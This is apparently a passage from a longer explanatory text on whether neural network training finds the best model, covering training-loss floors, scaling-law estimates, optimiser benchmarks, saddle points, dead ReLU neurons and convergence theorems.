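Squared error and cross-entropy can't be negative, so a model with a training loss of zero is a global minimum, and a model with a training loss of 0.02 is at most 0.02 above the global minimum. We can know this without examining any other models. The line y = a·x + b can fit its two training examples exactly, so its loss equals its gap from the optimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, the loss falls from 17 to about 0.0022 after ten full-gradient steps and to about 0.00016 after a hundred.

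Large networks can often interpolate, which means they fit every training example exactly. With cross-entropy, the loss gets close to zero but never reaches it, because a network with finite weights never gives a label a probability of exactly 1. If it gives every correct label a probability of 0.999, the loss is about 0.001. Sometimes the lowest possible loss is well above zero. If the training data contain the same photograph twice, labeled "beagle" once and "harrier" once, the best a model can do is give each label a probability of one half, and its average loss on the pair is then about 0.69.

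A training loss of zero also doesn't determine how well a model will do on new data. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (Lavie, Levi and Kahn, 2026) shows this by fitting a sum of polynomials, with one parameter per polynomial, to noisy samples of a smooth curve. As parameters are added, the training error falls, reaching zero when there are as many parameters as samples. The test error falls at first, then rises to a peak at that point, where the fitted curve passes through every sample but is badly wrong between them. With still more parameters, the test error falls again.

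All the models from the peak onwards are optimal on the training data, but some are good and others are very bad. When a model fits even the noise in its training data, Lavie and colleagues call the overfitting "benign" if the model still predicts well, "tempered" if the harm is clear but limited, and "catastrophic" if the predictions are wrong almost everywhere. The training loss is zero in all three cases, so we can't use it to distinguish them.

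### Deeper minima on handwritten digits

Quasi-Newton methods offer a way to test, at least on small networks, whether a search that found lower training losses than SGD would produce better models. Like SGD, they use gradients, but they also estimate the loss function's curvature, which is how the gradient changes as the network's weights change.

Newton's method uses curvature as well as the gradient, which lets it fit the straight line in one step. The second derivatives of the line's loss form a table H with rows (5, 3) and (3, 2). The method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of H, which has rows (2, −3) and (−3, 5). At a = b = 0 the gradient is (−13, −8), and the product is (−2, −1). Subtracting it from the parameters gives the exact answer, a = 2 and b = 1. For a network with 50,000 parameters, H would have 2.5 billion entries. L-BFGS, the best-known quasi-Newton method for large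 problems, avoids storing H by estimating its effect from recent changes in the parameters and the gradient.

An experiment on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images, compared L-BFGS with SGD on four small networks with tens of thousands of parameters: a fully connected network, a convolutional network (LeNet), an autoencoder (which compresses an image and reconstructs it) and an LSTM (a recurrent network). SGD used batches of 64 images, while L-BFGS used all the training images at every step and searched for the best step length. The experimenters ran each method on each network from 75 random starting points and kept the 48 runs with the lowest training loss.

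L-BFGS reached a considerably lower average training loss than SGD on all four networks. On every network except the autoencoder, its test loss fell at first and then rose sharply, so continued training made those models worse at predicting new images. With early stopping, which keeps the weights from when the test loss was lowest, the two methods had similar test losses, so missing much deeper minima did SGD little or no harm on new data.

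The two methods also ended in different parts of the model space. L-BFGS produced more widely spread weights, as their standard deviations show:

| Network | SGD, lowest training loss | L-BFGS, lowest training loss | SGD, early stopping | L-BFGS, early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.139 | 0.234 | 0.103 | 0.122 |
| LeNet | 0.088 | 0.108 | 0.071 | 0.080 |
| Autoencoder | 0.085 | 0.160 | 0.085 | 0.161 |
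| LSTM | 0.324 | 0.733 | 0.259 | 0.476 |

Early stopping brings the two methods much closer on the first two networks but leaves a clear difference on the other two. The experimenters also looked for low-loss paths between pairs of trained models and recorded the highest loss along each path. These peaks were lower between models trained with SGD than between models trained with L-BFGS, except on the autoencoder. Each peak is only an upper limit on the loss that a path between the two models must reach, because a better path might exist, but the experimenters used the same path-finding program for both methods.

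The experiment is good evidence that a lower training loss does not always mean a better model, but weaker evidence about why. SGD used small batches and ignored curvature, and either difference from L-BFGS could explain the results. Early stopping also relied on the test images, which makes both methods' test losses look slightly better than they would on fresh images. L-BFGS can also generalise well. In 2011, a convolutional network trained with L-BFGS reached an error rate of 0.69 per cent on MNIST, at the time the best result for a method that used neither distorted copies of the images nor pretraining.

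### A fitted floor for language

The lowest possible loss for a language model on new text is well above zero, because many sentences could continue in more than one way, just as the photograph has two labels. The average of this unavoidable loss over all text is the entropy of the text. Nobody knows its value, so researchers estimate it by training many models and extrapolating from their losses.

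The usual tool is a scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model or the amount of data. Lavie and colleagues give a common form for models with N parameters and plentiful data:

L(N) ≈ (N_c/N)^α + L_∞

N_c and α are constants that depend on the type of model and the task. As N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero and the loss approaches L_∞, the estimated floor.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted a formula with both size and data in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022):

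L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss of an ideal predictor, so it corresponds to L* in Bottou and Bousquet's division. The second term is the approximation error, the extra loss of a perfectly trained model with N parameters. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the third term to a limited sample of text and to training that stops before it has converged, so it combines the estimation error and the optimisation error. The formula can't separate these two errors because each batch in these training runs consisted of new text, so more data also meant more steps.

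They estimated E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Their model Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For Chinchilla, the second term is 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34, or about 0.08, and the third is 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28, or about 0.16, so the predicted loss is 1.94. On this estimate, limited data and unfinished training together add about twice as much to the loss as the limited size of the network.

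In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed the data from a graph in the original paper and refitted the same formula. They found a higher floor and quite different constants for the third term (B = 2,085 and β = 0.366).

| Fit | Floor, E | Model size | Data and training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

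The totals differ by less than 2 per cent, but the third term falls by half. A loss that is 0.16 too high means the model gives the actual next token a probability about 15 per cent too low, taking the geometric average over the text. With the second fit, the probability is about 7 per cent too low. The experiments measure only the total loss. Estimating how much of it is unavoidable requires extrapolating the curve far beyond the largest model in the data, and a small change in the curve can move that estimate by more than 0.1.

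A more serious limitation is that every point on the curve comes from a model trained with much the same method. If SGD and its variants always missed some much better set of models, whatever the model size and amount of data, the losses would still fall smoothly, and the fit would include the resulting extra loss in E. The third term therefore estimates how much the same recipe would gain from more data and longer training, not the distance to the global minimum.

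Lavie and colleagues warn against treating scaling laws like laws of physics. The exponents can depend on how researchers prepare the data and on whether the network learns new internal features during training. Even the form of the equation may be an artefact of fits with too few free constants. The formula is still useful for planning, which depends far more on the predicted total than on the split between its parts.

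### How much better optimisers do

If a new training recipe reaches a lower loss than the standard one with the same architecture, data and compute, the standard recipe's loss was above the lowest achievable loss by at least the difference. We can conclude this without knowing what the lowest achievable loss is.

The standard optimiser for pretraining language models is AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. Researchers have proposed many replacements and claimed that several, including Sophia and Muon, could train a model twice as fast. Wen and colleagues tested AdamW and ten rivals on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, using one to eight times the 20 tokens per parameter that Hoffmann and colleagues' work suggests. They measured speed by the number of tokens a method needs to reach a given loss, so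 a speed-up of 1.4 means that AdamW needs 1.4 times as many tokens.

The fastest methods, including Muon, Soap and Kron, multiply the gradient of each weight matrix by other matrices, whereas Adam only rescales each parameter's step separately. In the straight-line example, the two 3s in the table H mean that the best change in a depends on the change in b. Multiplying by a matrix can account for this, as Newton's method did, but separate scale factors for a and b can't. For models of up to 520 million parameters, the matrix-based methods gave a speed-up of about 1.3. No method exceeded 1.4 at any size.

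For the largest models, with 1.2 billion parameters and eight times the usual data, the speed-up was only about 1.1. Matrix multiplication also makes each step slower, by up to 10 per cent in a good implementation, which could cancel nearly all of that gain. A speed-up of 1.1 is roughly equivalent to training on 10 per cent more data. Putting that increase into the third term of the two fits above lowers the loss by between 0.005 and 0.008 for a model of this size. This conversion is rough, since the fits come from different text and somewhat different models, but it suggests that changing the optimiser gains very little at this scale.

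Much of the apparent advantage of new optimisers came from comparing them with badly tuned versions of AdamW. Many earlier comparisons took their settings from the recipe for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Wen and colleagues found that changing only the learning rate in that recipe could make AdamW up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. Using the same settings for every optimiser doesn't make a comparison fair, because the best settings can differ widely. Lion, another optimiser, worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with about 0.1 for AdamW.

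Comparing methods partway through training also causes mistakes. Their loss curves can cross several times as the learning rate shrinks towards the end, so a method that is ahead at the halfway point may finish behind.

Wen and colleagues tuned each method's settings one at a time, repeating the process until no change helped, for models of up to about half a billion parameters. They then extrapolated from these results to choose settings for the largest models. Even careful comparisons disagree. Working at about the same time, Andrei Semenov and colleagues found that the optimisers Mars and AdEMaMix beat Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon faster than Mars. Wen and colleagues suspect that batch size explains most of the difference. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of at most 0.1 million tokens, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million.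 Mars and AdEMaMix reduce the noise in the gradient, which helps most when batches are small. The amount of data also matters. Muon was the best method at lower ratios of data to parameters but fell behind Soap and Kron at eight times the usual ratio.

These results show that better tuning or a better optimiser could lower the loss of most standard recipes with the same number of tokens. But all the methods compared are variants of the same local search, so they could all miss the same better models, and comparing them would not reveal it. The shrinking speed-up therefore does not show that AdamW gets closer to the best possible model as networks grow. The trend above 1.2 billion parameters is also unclear, and the developers of Kimi K2, a much larger model, chose a variant of Muon.

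### When data is scarce and compute is not

Comparisons of optimisers assume that training stops when the compute runs out. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) instead studies how low the loss on new text can go with a fixed amount of training text and no limit on compute. This matters because computing power is growing much faster than the supply of web text.

With a fixed amount of text, using more compute means making repeated passes over the same text, training larger networks, or both, and the model can start to overfit. The researchers countered this with stronger regularisation, which means changes to training, such as weight decay, that discourage a model from fitting its training data too closely. With suitable regularisation, the loss on new text kept falling as the networks grew, following a simple power law. They extended this curve to an infinitely large network and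 used the limit as an estimate of the lowest loss the recipe could reach.

Training an ensemble was an even better use of the compute. An ensemble is a group of models that start from different random weights, train separately and combine their predictions. As more models were added, the ensemble's loss approached a considerably lower limit than a single network's loss did as the network grew. The best recipe combined repeated passes, regularisation, larger networks and larger ensembles. To match its estimated limit on 200 million tokens of text, the baseline recipe would need about 1.03 billion tokens, or 5.17 times as much data.

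These limits are extrapolated, so they have the same weakness as the fitted floor for language. The gain in data efficiency is still much larger than the factor of 1.1 to 1.4 from changing the optimiser, though the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first assumes unlimited compute and the second is measured in tokens over an ordinary training run. Regularisation and ensembling mainly reduce what Bottou and Bousquet call the estimation error, so most of the gain has little to do with minimising the training loss more exactly. Regularisation usually raises the training loss, and an ensemble helps because its members make different mistakes on new text.

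An ensemble lies outside the model space of a single network, so its success doesn't by itself prove that SGD missed a better candidate in that space. Stronger evidence comes from distillation, in which the researchers trained one network to imitate the ensemble's predictions. This network was one-eighth the ensemble's size and kept 83 per cent of its advantage. A single setting of the weights can therefore achieve most of the improvement, and gradient descent can find such a setting when it learns from the ensemble's predictions.

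## Why nothing guarantees the best model

The distilled network shows that there can be much better weights than the ones ordinary training finds. No general theorem about SGD rules this out. The usual explanation is that SGD uses only local information, the gradient at its current weights, and that the loss of a neural network is not convex, which means roughly that it isn't shaped like a single bowl. Local information about such a loss does not in general reveal where the global minimum is, so there is no general guarantee that SGD will find it.

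The lack of a general guarantee doesn't exclude guarantees for particular kinds of network and data, and it doesn't imply that SGD usually ends far from the best model. Non-convexity alone is also not enough to rule out a guarantee, because some non-convex losses are easy to minimise.

### What local information leaves out

The earlier loss, L(w) = 3w⁴ + 4w³ − 12w² + 32, has a local minimum of 27 at w = 1 and a global minimum of 0 at w = −2. A search that starts at w = 0.5 and takes small steps visits only settings between 0.5 and 1. Suppose a second loss is identical except to the left of zero, where it falls from 32 to 30 as w decreases and then stays level. Its global minimum is at w = 1. The search receives the same gradients for both losses, so it stops at w = 1 in both cases, although that is the best setting only for the second. Using those gradients more cleverly would not help, because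 the losses differ only to the left of zero, where the search never goes.

Long steps can sometimes cross the hill. With a learning rate of 0.12, the first step from w = 0.5 goes to 1.4 and the second to −1.34. If the learning rate then drops to 0.01, the search ends at the global minimum. But long steps can also prevent a search from settling at the global minimum, because the valley around it is steeper. With a learning rate of 0.04, a search that starts near w = 1 settles there, while one that starts near w = −2 overshoots and cannot settle. Momentum and batch noise can also carry a search over a hill, but neither they nor long steps reveal whether the valley it has reached is the lowest.

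Checking every possible setting is hopeless when a model has many parameters. Suppose the loss is flat except for one dip, which spans a tenth of each parameter's range. With ten parameters, the dip fills one of 10¹⁰ boxes of that size. The gradient is zero in all the others, so a search has to try about 5 billion boxes on average. *Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) cites Nemirovski and Yudin for the general result that finding even an approximate global minimum of a non-convex function is intractable. But a neural network's loss is not an arbitrary function, so this result alone doesn't show that the same is true for networks.

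### What a convex loss would guarantee

A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. The loss for fitting a line y = a·x + b is an example. A tangent plane to a convex loss never rises above the graph, so the gradient at one setting limits how low the loss can be everywhere else. If the gradient has length G and the best setting is a distance D away, the loss is at most G·D above its minimum.

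After its first step, the line had a = 1.3 and b = 0.8. The gradient there is (−4.1, −2.5), with length 4.8, and the best setting is 0.73 away. Because the loss is convex, it is above the minimum by at most the product of that length and distance, which is 3.5. The actual gap is 1.685. Where the gradient is zero, this limit is also zero, so every stationary point of a convex loss is a global minimum.

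*Stochastic First- and Zeroth-order Methods for Nonconvex Stochastic Programming* (Ghadimi and Lan, 2013) proves that SGD with suitable learning rates brings a smooth convex loss, on average, to within any tolerance ε of its minimum in order 1/ε² steps, provided the noise in the gradient has limited variance. A tolerance ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many steps.

### Why a network's loss is not convex

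Swapping two hidden neurons, along with all their weights, gives a different point in the model space that computes the same function. Halfway between these two points, both neurons have the same weights, so the network effectively has one fewer neuron and its loss is usually higher than at either point. If the loss were convex, it could never be higher halfway than at both ends.

The two-weight network f(x) = w₂·w₁·x is a simple example of this. Suppose the only training example has input 1 and target 1, so the loss is (1 − w₁w₂)². The loss is zero when the weights (w₁, w₂) are (1, 1) or (−1, −1), but it is 1 at (0, 0), halfway between them.

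Yet this loss has no bad local minima. Its only stationary points are the origin, which is a saddle point, and the settings with w₁w₂ = 1, which are all global minima. The squared length of the gradient equals 4(w₁² + w₂²) times the loss, so while the weights stay away from the origin, the gradient can approach zero only if the loss does too. *Non-convergence to global minimizers for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization* (Jentzen and Riekert, 2024) points to a general version of this condition, the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality. It requires the squared length of the gradient to be at least some fixed positive multiple of the gap between the loss and its minimum. This condition is weaker than convexity but is enough for convergence to a global minimum.

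A non-convex loss can therefore still come with a guarantee. The guarantee fails if the search can stop, or get stuck for a very long time, where the loss is still too high.

### What SGD will reach

For smooth losses that are not convex, Ghadimi and Lan proved only that SGD reaches settings where the gradient is small. Their proof adds up the progress made over N steps. Let K be a bound on how fast the gradient changes from place to place, σ² the variance of the gradient noise, and Δ the difference between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. If the learning rate η is at most 1/K, each step lowers the loss on average by at least η/2 times the squared length of the gradient, minus at most η²Kσ²/2 for the harm that noise does. Since the loss cannot fall by more than Δ in total, the average squared gradient over the N steps is at most

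2Δ/(N·η) + η·K·σ²

A smaller learning rate reduces the second term but increases the first. With the learning rate that best balances the two, reducing the typical gradient length to ε takes about 8ΔKσ²/ε⁴ steps. If Δ, K and σ all equal 1, reaching a length of 0.1 takes 80,000 steps and reaching 0.01 takes 800 million.

No other method that relies only on noisy gradients can do fundamentally better in the worst case. Arjevani and colleagues proved this with a loss in which each parameter starts to matter only after the search has moved the one before it. To reach a gradient of length ε, a search has to get through about 1/ε² parameters, and because of the noise, only about an ε² share of the gradients reveal the next one. Ignoring constants, reaching a gradient of length 0.1 means finding 100 parameters in turn, each of which takes about 100 gradients, for a total of 10,000. If the gradient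 noise also varies smoothly from place to place, the best methods need only order 1/ε³ steps, and Arjevani and colleagues proved that no method can improve on this either.

A bigger problem than slow worst-case progress is that a point can meet the goal without being the best model. The poor local minimum at w = 1 meets it exactly, and so would a saddle point.

### Getting away from saddle points

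The two-weight network shows how a search can run into a saddle point. At w₁ = 0.5, w₂ = −0.5 the loss is 1.56, and a full gradient step with a learning rate of 0.1 leads to (0.375, −0.375). Further steps continue along the same line to the saddle point at the origin, where the loss is 1. Batch noise can't move the weights off this line, even with more training examples, because every example's gradient there points along it.

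A very small push off the line is enough to escape. If both weights start at 0.001, each step increases them by about 20 per cent. After 30 steps the loss has fallen only from 1 to 0.90, but after another 15 it is below 0.001. This is why training can seem to make no progress for a long time and then suddenly improve.

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) proved a formal version of this idea in *Escaping From Saddle Points*. They call a saddle point strict if the loss curves downwards in at least one direction from it. If all the saddle points of a smooth loss are strict and its local minima are bowl-shaped, SGD with a little extra random noise in every step gets close to a local minimum in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The extra noise matters because, as on the line above, ordinary batch noise may not move the model in the one direction that leads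 down.

A polynomial number of steps can still be very large. The 2015 bound grows with the fourth power of the number of parameters d, which is 10²⁴ for a million parameters. *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (Jin, Ge and colleagues, 2017) reduced this dependence to powers of log d, which is about 14 for a million parameters, for full-gradient descent with occasional random pushes. *On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (Jin, Netrapalli and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to SGD. If the gradients on individual batches change smoothly, escaping saddle points takes order 1/ε⁴ steps, apart from logarithmic factors, where ε is the target gradient size. This is about as many steps as SGD needs to reach any point with a gradient that small.

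The pushes matter for these guarantees. Without them, gradient descent from a random starting point will almost certainly not converge to a strict saddle point, but *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) shows that it can take exponential time to escape one.

Some saddle points are not strict. At the origin, x² + y⁴ and x² − y⁴ have the same value, gradient and second derivatives, but the first has a minimum there and the second has a saddle point. Jin and colleagues note that telling saddle points from local minima is NP-hard in general, so nobody expects a fast method that works in every case.

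Every local minimum is as good as the global one in certain formulations of matrix completion, which fills in missing entries of a table, and of tensor decomposition, which breaks a multidimensional table into simple parts. For these problems, escaping saddle points is enough to find an optimal solution, so the theorems give a full guarantee even though the loss is not convex. For neural networks in general, a local minimum may be as poor as w = 1 in the example.

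### Networks without a nonlinearity

The theorems also assume that one bound K covers the whole model space, but this assumption fails even for the two-weight network. The derivative with respect to w₁ changes at a rate of 2w₂² as w₁ changes. This rate is 2 when w₂ = 1 and 20,000 when w₂ = 100, so no fixed learning rate is safe everywhere. To use the theorems, one would first have to prove that the weights stay within some limit.

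Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026), in *Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Learning Linear Neural Networks*, did this for deep linear networks. Like the two-weight network, these networks multiply their input by one set of weights after another without replacing negative sums with zero. The proof adds to the squared error a penalty that grows quickly when the weights become large. It also requires learning rates that shrink to zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite. With probability one, the weights then stay bounded and SGD converges to the set of stationary points.

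This set can include saddle points, such as the origin in the two-weight example, so the theorem doesn't guarantee a global minimum. Without the penalty, the question is still open for SGD. Earlier work proved that an idealised version of training, with infinitely small steps and no batch noise, reaches a global minimum from almost every starting point for deep linear networks of suitable dimensions. Nobody had a comparable convergence proof for SGD before 2026, even for networks that can only compute linear functions, which is a sign of how few guarantees exist for ordinary networks.

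### Data that no fast method can fit

The limits so far apply to methods that get information about the loss only through gradients. Someone training a network also knows the architecture and every training example, and a cleverer algorithm might use this information to find the best weights. Hardness results make it unlikely that any such algorithm would work for every possible dataset.

In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, first presented in 1988, Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest studied a network with two hidden neurons and one output neuron, each of which outputs 1 if its weighted sum exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. They proved that deciding whether any weights classify all the training examples correctly is NP-complete. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and a fast method for this one would also give fast methods for thousands of others, including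 scheduling and routing problems.

Daniel Bertschinger and colleagues proved a related result in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃R-Complete* (2022) for networks with two inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer of more modern neurons, which replace negative sums with zero. Finding the best weights for such a network is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers, which is at least as hard as any problem in NP.

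Both proofs construct special datasets that encode other hard problems. They show that no fast algorithm can succeed on all datasets, unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false. The constructed datasets look nothing like photographs or web text, so the proofs don't show that those are hard to fit. The difficulty also depends on the network being small for its data. Two threshold neurons may be unable to fit a thousand examples, or may fit them only with weights that are very hard to find, but fitting them is easy with a thousand hidden neurons. The proofs support the claim that there is no general guarantee, but they provide little evidence about the chance of success in an ordinary training run.

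### A neuron that cannot recover

A search can also get stuck on data that are very easy to fit. Consider a network with a single hidden neuron:

f(x) = v·max(0, w·x + b)

ReLU, the function max(0, z), replaces negative numbers with zero. The training examples are (0.5, 0.5) and (1, 1), and training starts at w = −1, b = −0.5 and v = 1. The neuron's weighted sum is −1 for the first input and −1.5 for the second, so its output is zero both times. The mean squared error is (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625.

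Slight changes to the parameters leave the output at zero, so every derivative is zero, as in the flat region of Cotra's ten-weight network. Engineers call a neuron in this state dead. A perfect fit exists at w = 1, b = 0, v = 1, but a zero gradient gives no direction toward it.

The usual remedies don't help. The gradient is zero on every example, so it is zero on every batch. Momentum has no earlier steps to carry over, and Adam averages a series of zeros. Weight decay shrinks w and b towards zero, but their weighted sums stay negative. A random push does nothing unless it changes w and b by a combined distance of at least 0.89. No nearby setting has a lower loss, so this one counts as a local minimum rather than a saddle point, and a theorem about escaping strict saddle points doesn't rule out a search stopping there.

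Bad luck of this kind is common in such a small network. If w and b are drawn independently from a standard normal distribution, the neuron has a 45 per cent chance of starting dead. Adding more inputs between 0.5 and 1 does not change this probability, because a straight line that is negative at both ends is negative in between. With several hidden neurons that start independently, the chances are as follows.

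| Hidden neurons | All dead | At least three dead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 0% |
| 5 | 1.8% | 41% |
| 10 | 0.03% | 90% |
| 20 | 0.00001% | 99.9% |

As the network grows, it becomes almost certain to contain both dead and live neurons. Whether training can reach the global minimum then depends on whether that minimum requires all the neurons.

### When larger networks almost always miss the minimum

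*Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning* (Do, Hannibal and Jentzen, 2025) studies the case in which every neuron is needed. It considers fully connected ReLU networks trained on squared error from random starting weights, and assumes that the lowest achievable loss stays above zero as the networks grow. Under this and some milder assumptions, the probability that training never reaches the lowest achievable loss tends to one at least exponentially fast as the first hidden layer gets wider or the network gets deeper. The theorem holds for SGD, momentum, Adam and several other variants, with any learning rates.

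The proof depends on dead neurons in the first hidden layer. Wider networks almost always start with at least three, which stay dead throughout training. Do and colleagues prove that the lowest loss possible with three dead neurons is strictly higher than with all neurons available.

For a single hidden layer, it is easy to see how three more live neurons can help. The combination

10·max(0, x − 0.4) − 20·max(0, x − 0.5) + 10·max(0, x − 0.6)

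equals 1 at x = 0.5 and 0 everywhere below 0.4 and above 0.6. If a network makes an error at x = 0.5 and no other training input lies between 0.4 and 0.6, adding a suitable multiple of this bump corrects the error without changing any other training prediction. A narrower bump works if the inputs are closer together. Do and colleagues assume that no two training inputs are identical, so there is always room for one. As long as the loss is above zero, there is an error to correct, and three dead neurons that could have corrected it are a permanent loss.

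The theorem doesn't give the size of this loss. With a million training examples, correcting an error of 0.1 on one of them lowers the mean squared error by 0.01/1,000,000, or 10⁻⁸. Training that fell short by only this much would still miss the global minimum. Do and colleagues stress that SGD may still train networks successfully. They argue that any such success must come from reaching losses close to the minimum, not the minimum itself.

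The theorem may also guarantee little for networks of realistic size, because its proof counts only neurons that are inactive for every possible input in a given range. A neuron was likely to meet this condition with one input between 0.5 and 1, but is very unlikely to meet it with many inputs that can be positive or negative. Suppose each input ranges from −1 to 1 and the weights and bias are again standard normal. With ten inputs, the chance that a neuron is inactive across the whole range is less than 1 in 70,000. With a hundred inputs it is below 10⁻⁸⁹, so even a network with billions of neurons would almost certainly have none. Neurons that are inactive only on the training examples may be more common, but the proof does not use them.

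An earlier theorem by Jentzen and Riekert covers networks with one hidden layer and uses the expected loss on new data instead of the training loss. It assumes that no setting of the network matches the target function exactly. Jentzen and Riekert also show why larger networks have more places where training can get stuck. Adding dead neurons to a small network at a local minimum gives a larger network that computes the same function and is also at a local minimum. A large network can therefore have local minima that come from many smaller ones, and they prove that these minima can have a series of different losses.

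Do, Jentzen and Riekert (2025), in *Non-convergence to the optimal risk for Adam and stochastic gradient descent optimization*, point out that it is not yet clear how to check such assumptions for a concrete problem. They prove a weaker result without these assumptions. For any fully connected network of fixed size, training has a nonzero probability of missing the lowest expected loss on new data. The result applies to ReLU and other activation functions that are flat over some interval, provided that the best prediction depends on the input. If all the neurons in one layer are dead, the network gives the same output for every input and so cannot reach the lowest loss.

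In very deep, narrow networks, a dead layer becomes likely. A ReLU layer's outputs are never negative, so the next layer is dead if all its weights and biases are negative. With two neurons per layer, each layer has six weights and biases. If each is equally likely to be positive or negative, the probability that a layer is dead is at least 1/64, and the chance of at least one dead layer in 200 is about 96 per cent or more. With a hundred neurons per layer, each layer has 10,100 weights and biases, and the probability that all are negative is 2⁻¹⁰¹⁰⁰, so no practical depth would make a dead layer likely in this way.

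### When very wide networks reach it

Other theorems seem to support the opposite conclusion. Jentzen and Riekert acknowledge several proofs that SGD reaches a global minimum with high probability when a network has many more parameters than training examples and can fit all the examples exactly. The best-known work on these very wide networks is by Arthur Jacot, Simon Du, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and their colleagues.

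A simplified case, in which training changes only the output weights, shows how extra neurons can help. The prediction is then a weighted sum of the hidden neurons' fixed outputs, as in linear regression, so the squared error is convex. Take two live neurons, max(0, x) and max(0, x − 0.6). For x = 0.5 their outputs are 0.5 and 0, and for x = 1 they are 1 and 0.4. For any two true values at these inputs, some pair of output weights fits both exactly, and gradient descent with a small enough learning rate will converge to it. Adding dead neurons changes nothing, because they only add zeros to the sum. Wider networks with random hidden neurons are more likely to contain enough live ones.

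The two sets of theorems are compatible because they make opposite assumptions about the lowest achievable loss. If it is zero and a network has more neurons than it needs, the live neurons can reach it without the dead ones. The risk is then that too few neurons are alive. In the table, the chance that all of them are dead falls to one in ten million with 20 neurons. That chance never reaches zero, but proofs that SGD succeeds "with high probability" allow for a small chance of failure. If the lowest achievable loss is above zero, three dead neurons are enough to prevent the network from reaching it, and the chance of having at least three rises to 99.9 per cent with 20 neurons.

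Which assumption holds depends on both the network and the data. A network with one input and 20 hidden ReLU neurons draws a curve with at most 21 straight pieces, so it can fit two examples exactly but not a million noisy ones. If the dataset stays the same while the network gets wider, the network will eventually fit every example, and the theorem of Do, Hannibal and Jentzen will no longer apply. The theorem can still apply to larger networks if they cannot fit all their data, for example because the dataset grows too.

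Neither set of theorems covers language models. The lowest achievable loss on a large collection of text is above zero, so the proofs for exact fitting don't apply. Many language models use smooth activation functions such as GELU, which resembles ReLU but is not exactly flat over any interval, so the proofs about dead neurons don't apply either. Nobody has proved whether SGD finds the global minimum for such a model.

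## Why training usually finds good models anyway

SGD usually works well in practice, even where no theorem guarantees it. It reaches a low training loss even though the loss is not convex. The model it finds also tends to generalise, meaning it does well on new data, although many other models with the same training loss would not. Explanations based on the shape of the loss address only the low training loss. Explanations based on how much of the model space good models occupy assume a low training loss and address only generalisation. Researchers have used SGD's step size and noise to explain both.

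### Saddle points in many dimensions

A stationary point is normally a local minimum only if the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Suppose each direction is equally likely to curve up or down, independently of the others. With one parameter, half of all stationary points are minima. With ten parameters, one in 1,024 is a minimum, and with a hundred, about one in 10³⁰. In both of these larger cases, almost all the other stationary points are saddle points.

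Fewer directions lead down when the loss is low. Even if each direction independently has a 99 per cent chance of curving upwards, only 37 per cent of stationary points are minima in a network with a hundred parameters, and fewer than one in 10⁴³ in a network with ten thousand. If this picture is right, a large network has local minima only where the loss can hardly fall any further.

*Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (Dauphin, Gulcehre and colleagues, 2014) gave the argument a firmer basis than coin tosses by using physicists' results on random Gaussian functions, which are surfaces with random but smoothly varying heights. On these surfaces, the share of directions that lead down from a stationary point rises with the loss, and local minima far above the global minimum become exponentially rare as the number of parameters grows.

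To check whether networks behave in the same way, Dauphin and colleagues sampled stationary points with high and low losses. They used Newton's method because it is attracted to saddle points, though this is a serious fault in a training method. On a small network with shrunken images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 (a standard set of colour photographs in ten classes), the stationary points with higher losses did have more directions leading down. Many other directions were almost flat, which can slow training further near a saddle point.

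Choromanska, Henaff and colleagues (2014), in *The Loss Surfaces of Multilayer Networks*, tried to explain why large networks gave similar test results from one training run to the next, unlike the small networks that many researchers had abandoned around 1990 as unreliable. They wrote a network's output as a sum over all the paths from an input to the output. Each path contributes its input multiplied by the weights along the path, if all its neurons are active. Under several assumptions, the loss then has the same form as the energy of a spin glass, a physics model of a magnet with irregularly aligned atoms. Mathematicians had already shown that nearly all local minima of this energy lie in a band just above the global minimum, and that the number outside the band shrinks exponentially with the size of the system. Choromanska and colleagues conjectured that SGD ends in this band. They also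 thought it pointless to search for the global minimum, because it often overfits.

The spin-glass argument is weakest in its assumptions. If an image has 784 pixels and the first hidden layer has 100 neurons, each pixel enters at least 100 paths. The spin-glass model treats these copies of one pixel as independent random numbers. It also treats whether a path is active as random and unrelated to the image. Choromanska and colleagues called their own assumptions "possibly unrealistic", and *The Loss Surfaces of Neural Networks with General Activation Functions* (Baskerville, Keating and colleagues, 2020) called them "very strong". Real networks also have poor local minima that would not be expected on a random surface, such as those caused by dead neurons. The experiment by Dauphin and colleagues is better evidence because it used an actual network, although a small one. It showed that poor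 stationary points tend to be saddles, which does not rule out poor local minima.

### Paths between good models

Local minima also matter less if low-loss paths connect them. In 2018, Timur Garipov and colleagues reported that simple curves in the model space can connect two separately trained networks, with almost no change in loss or accuracy along the way.

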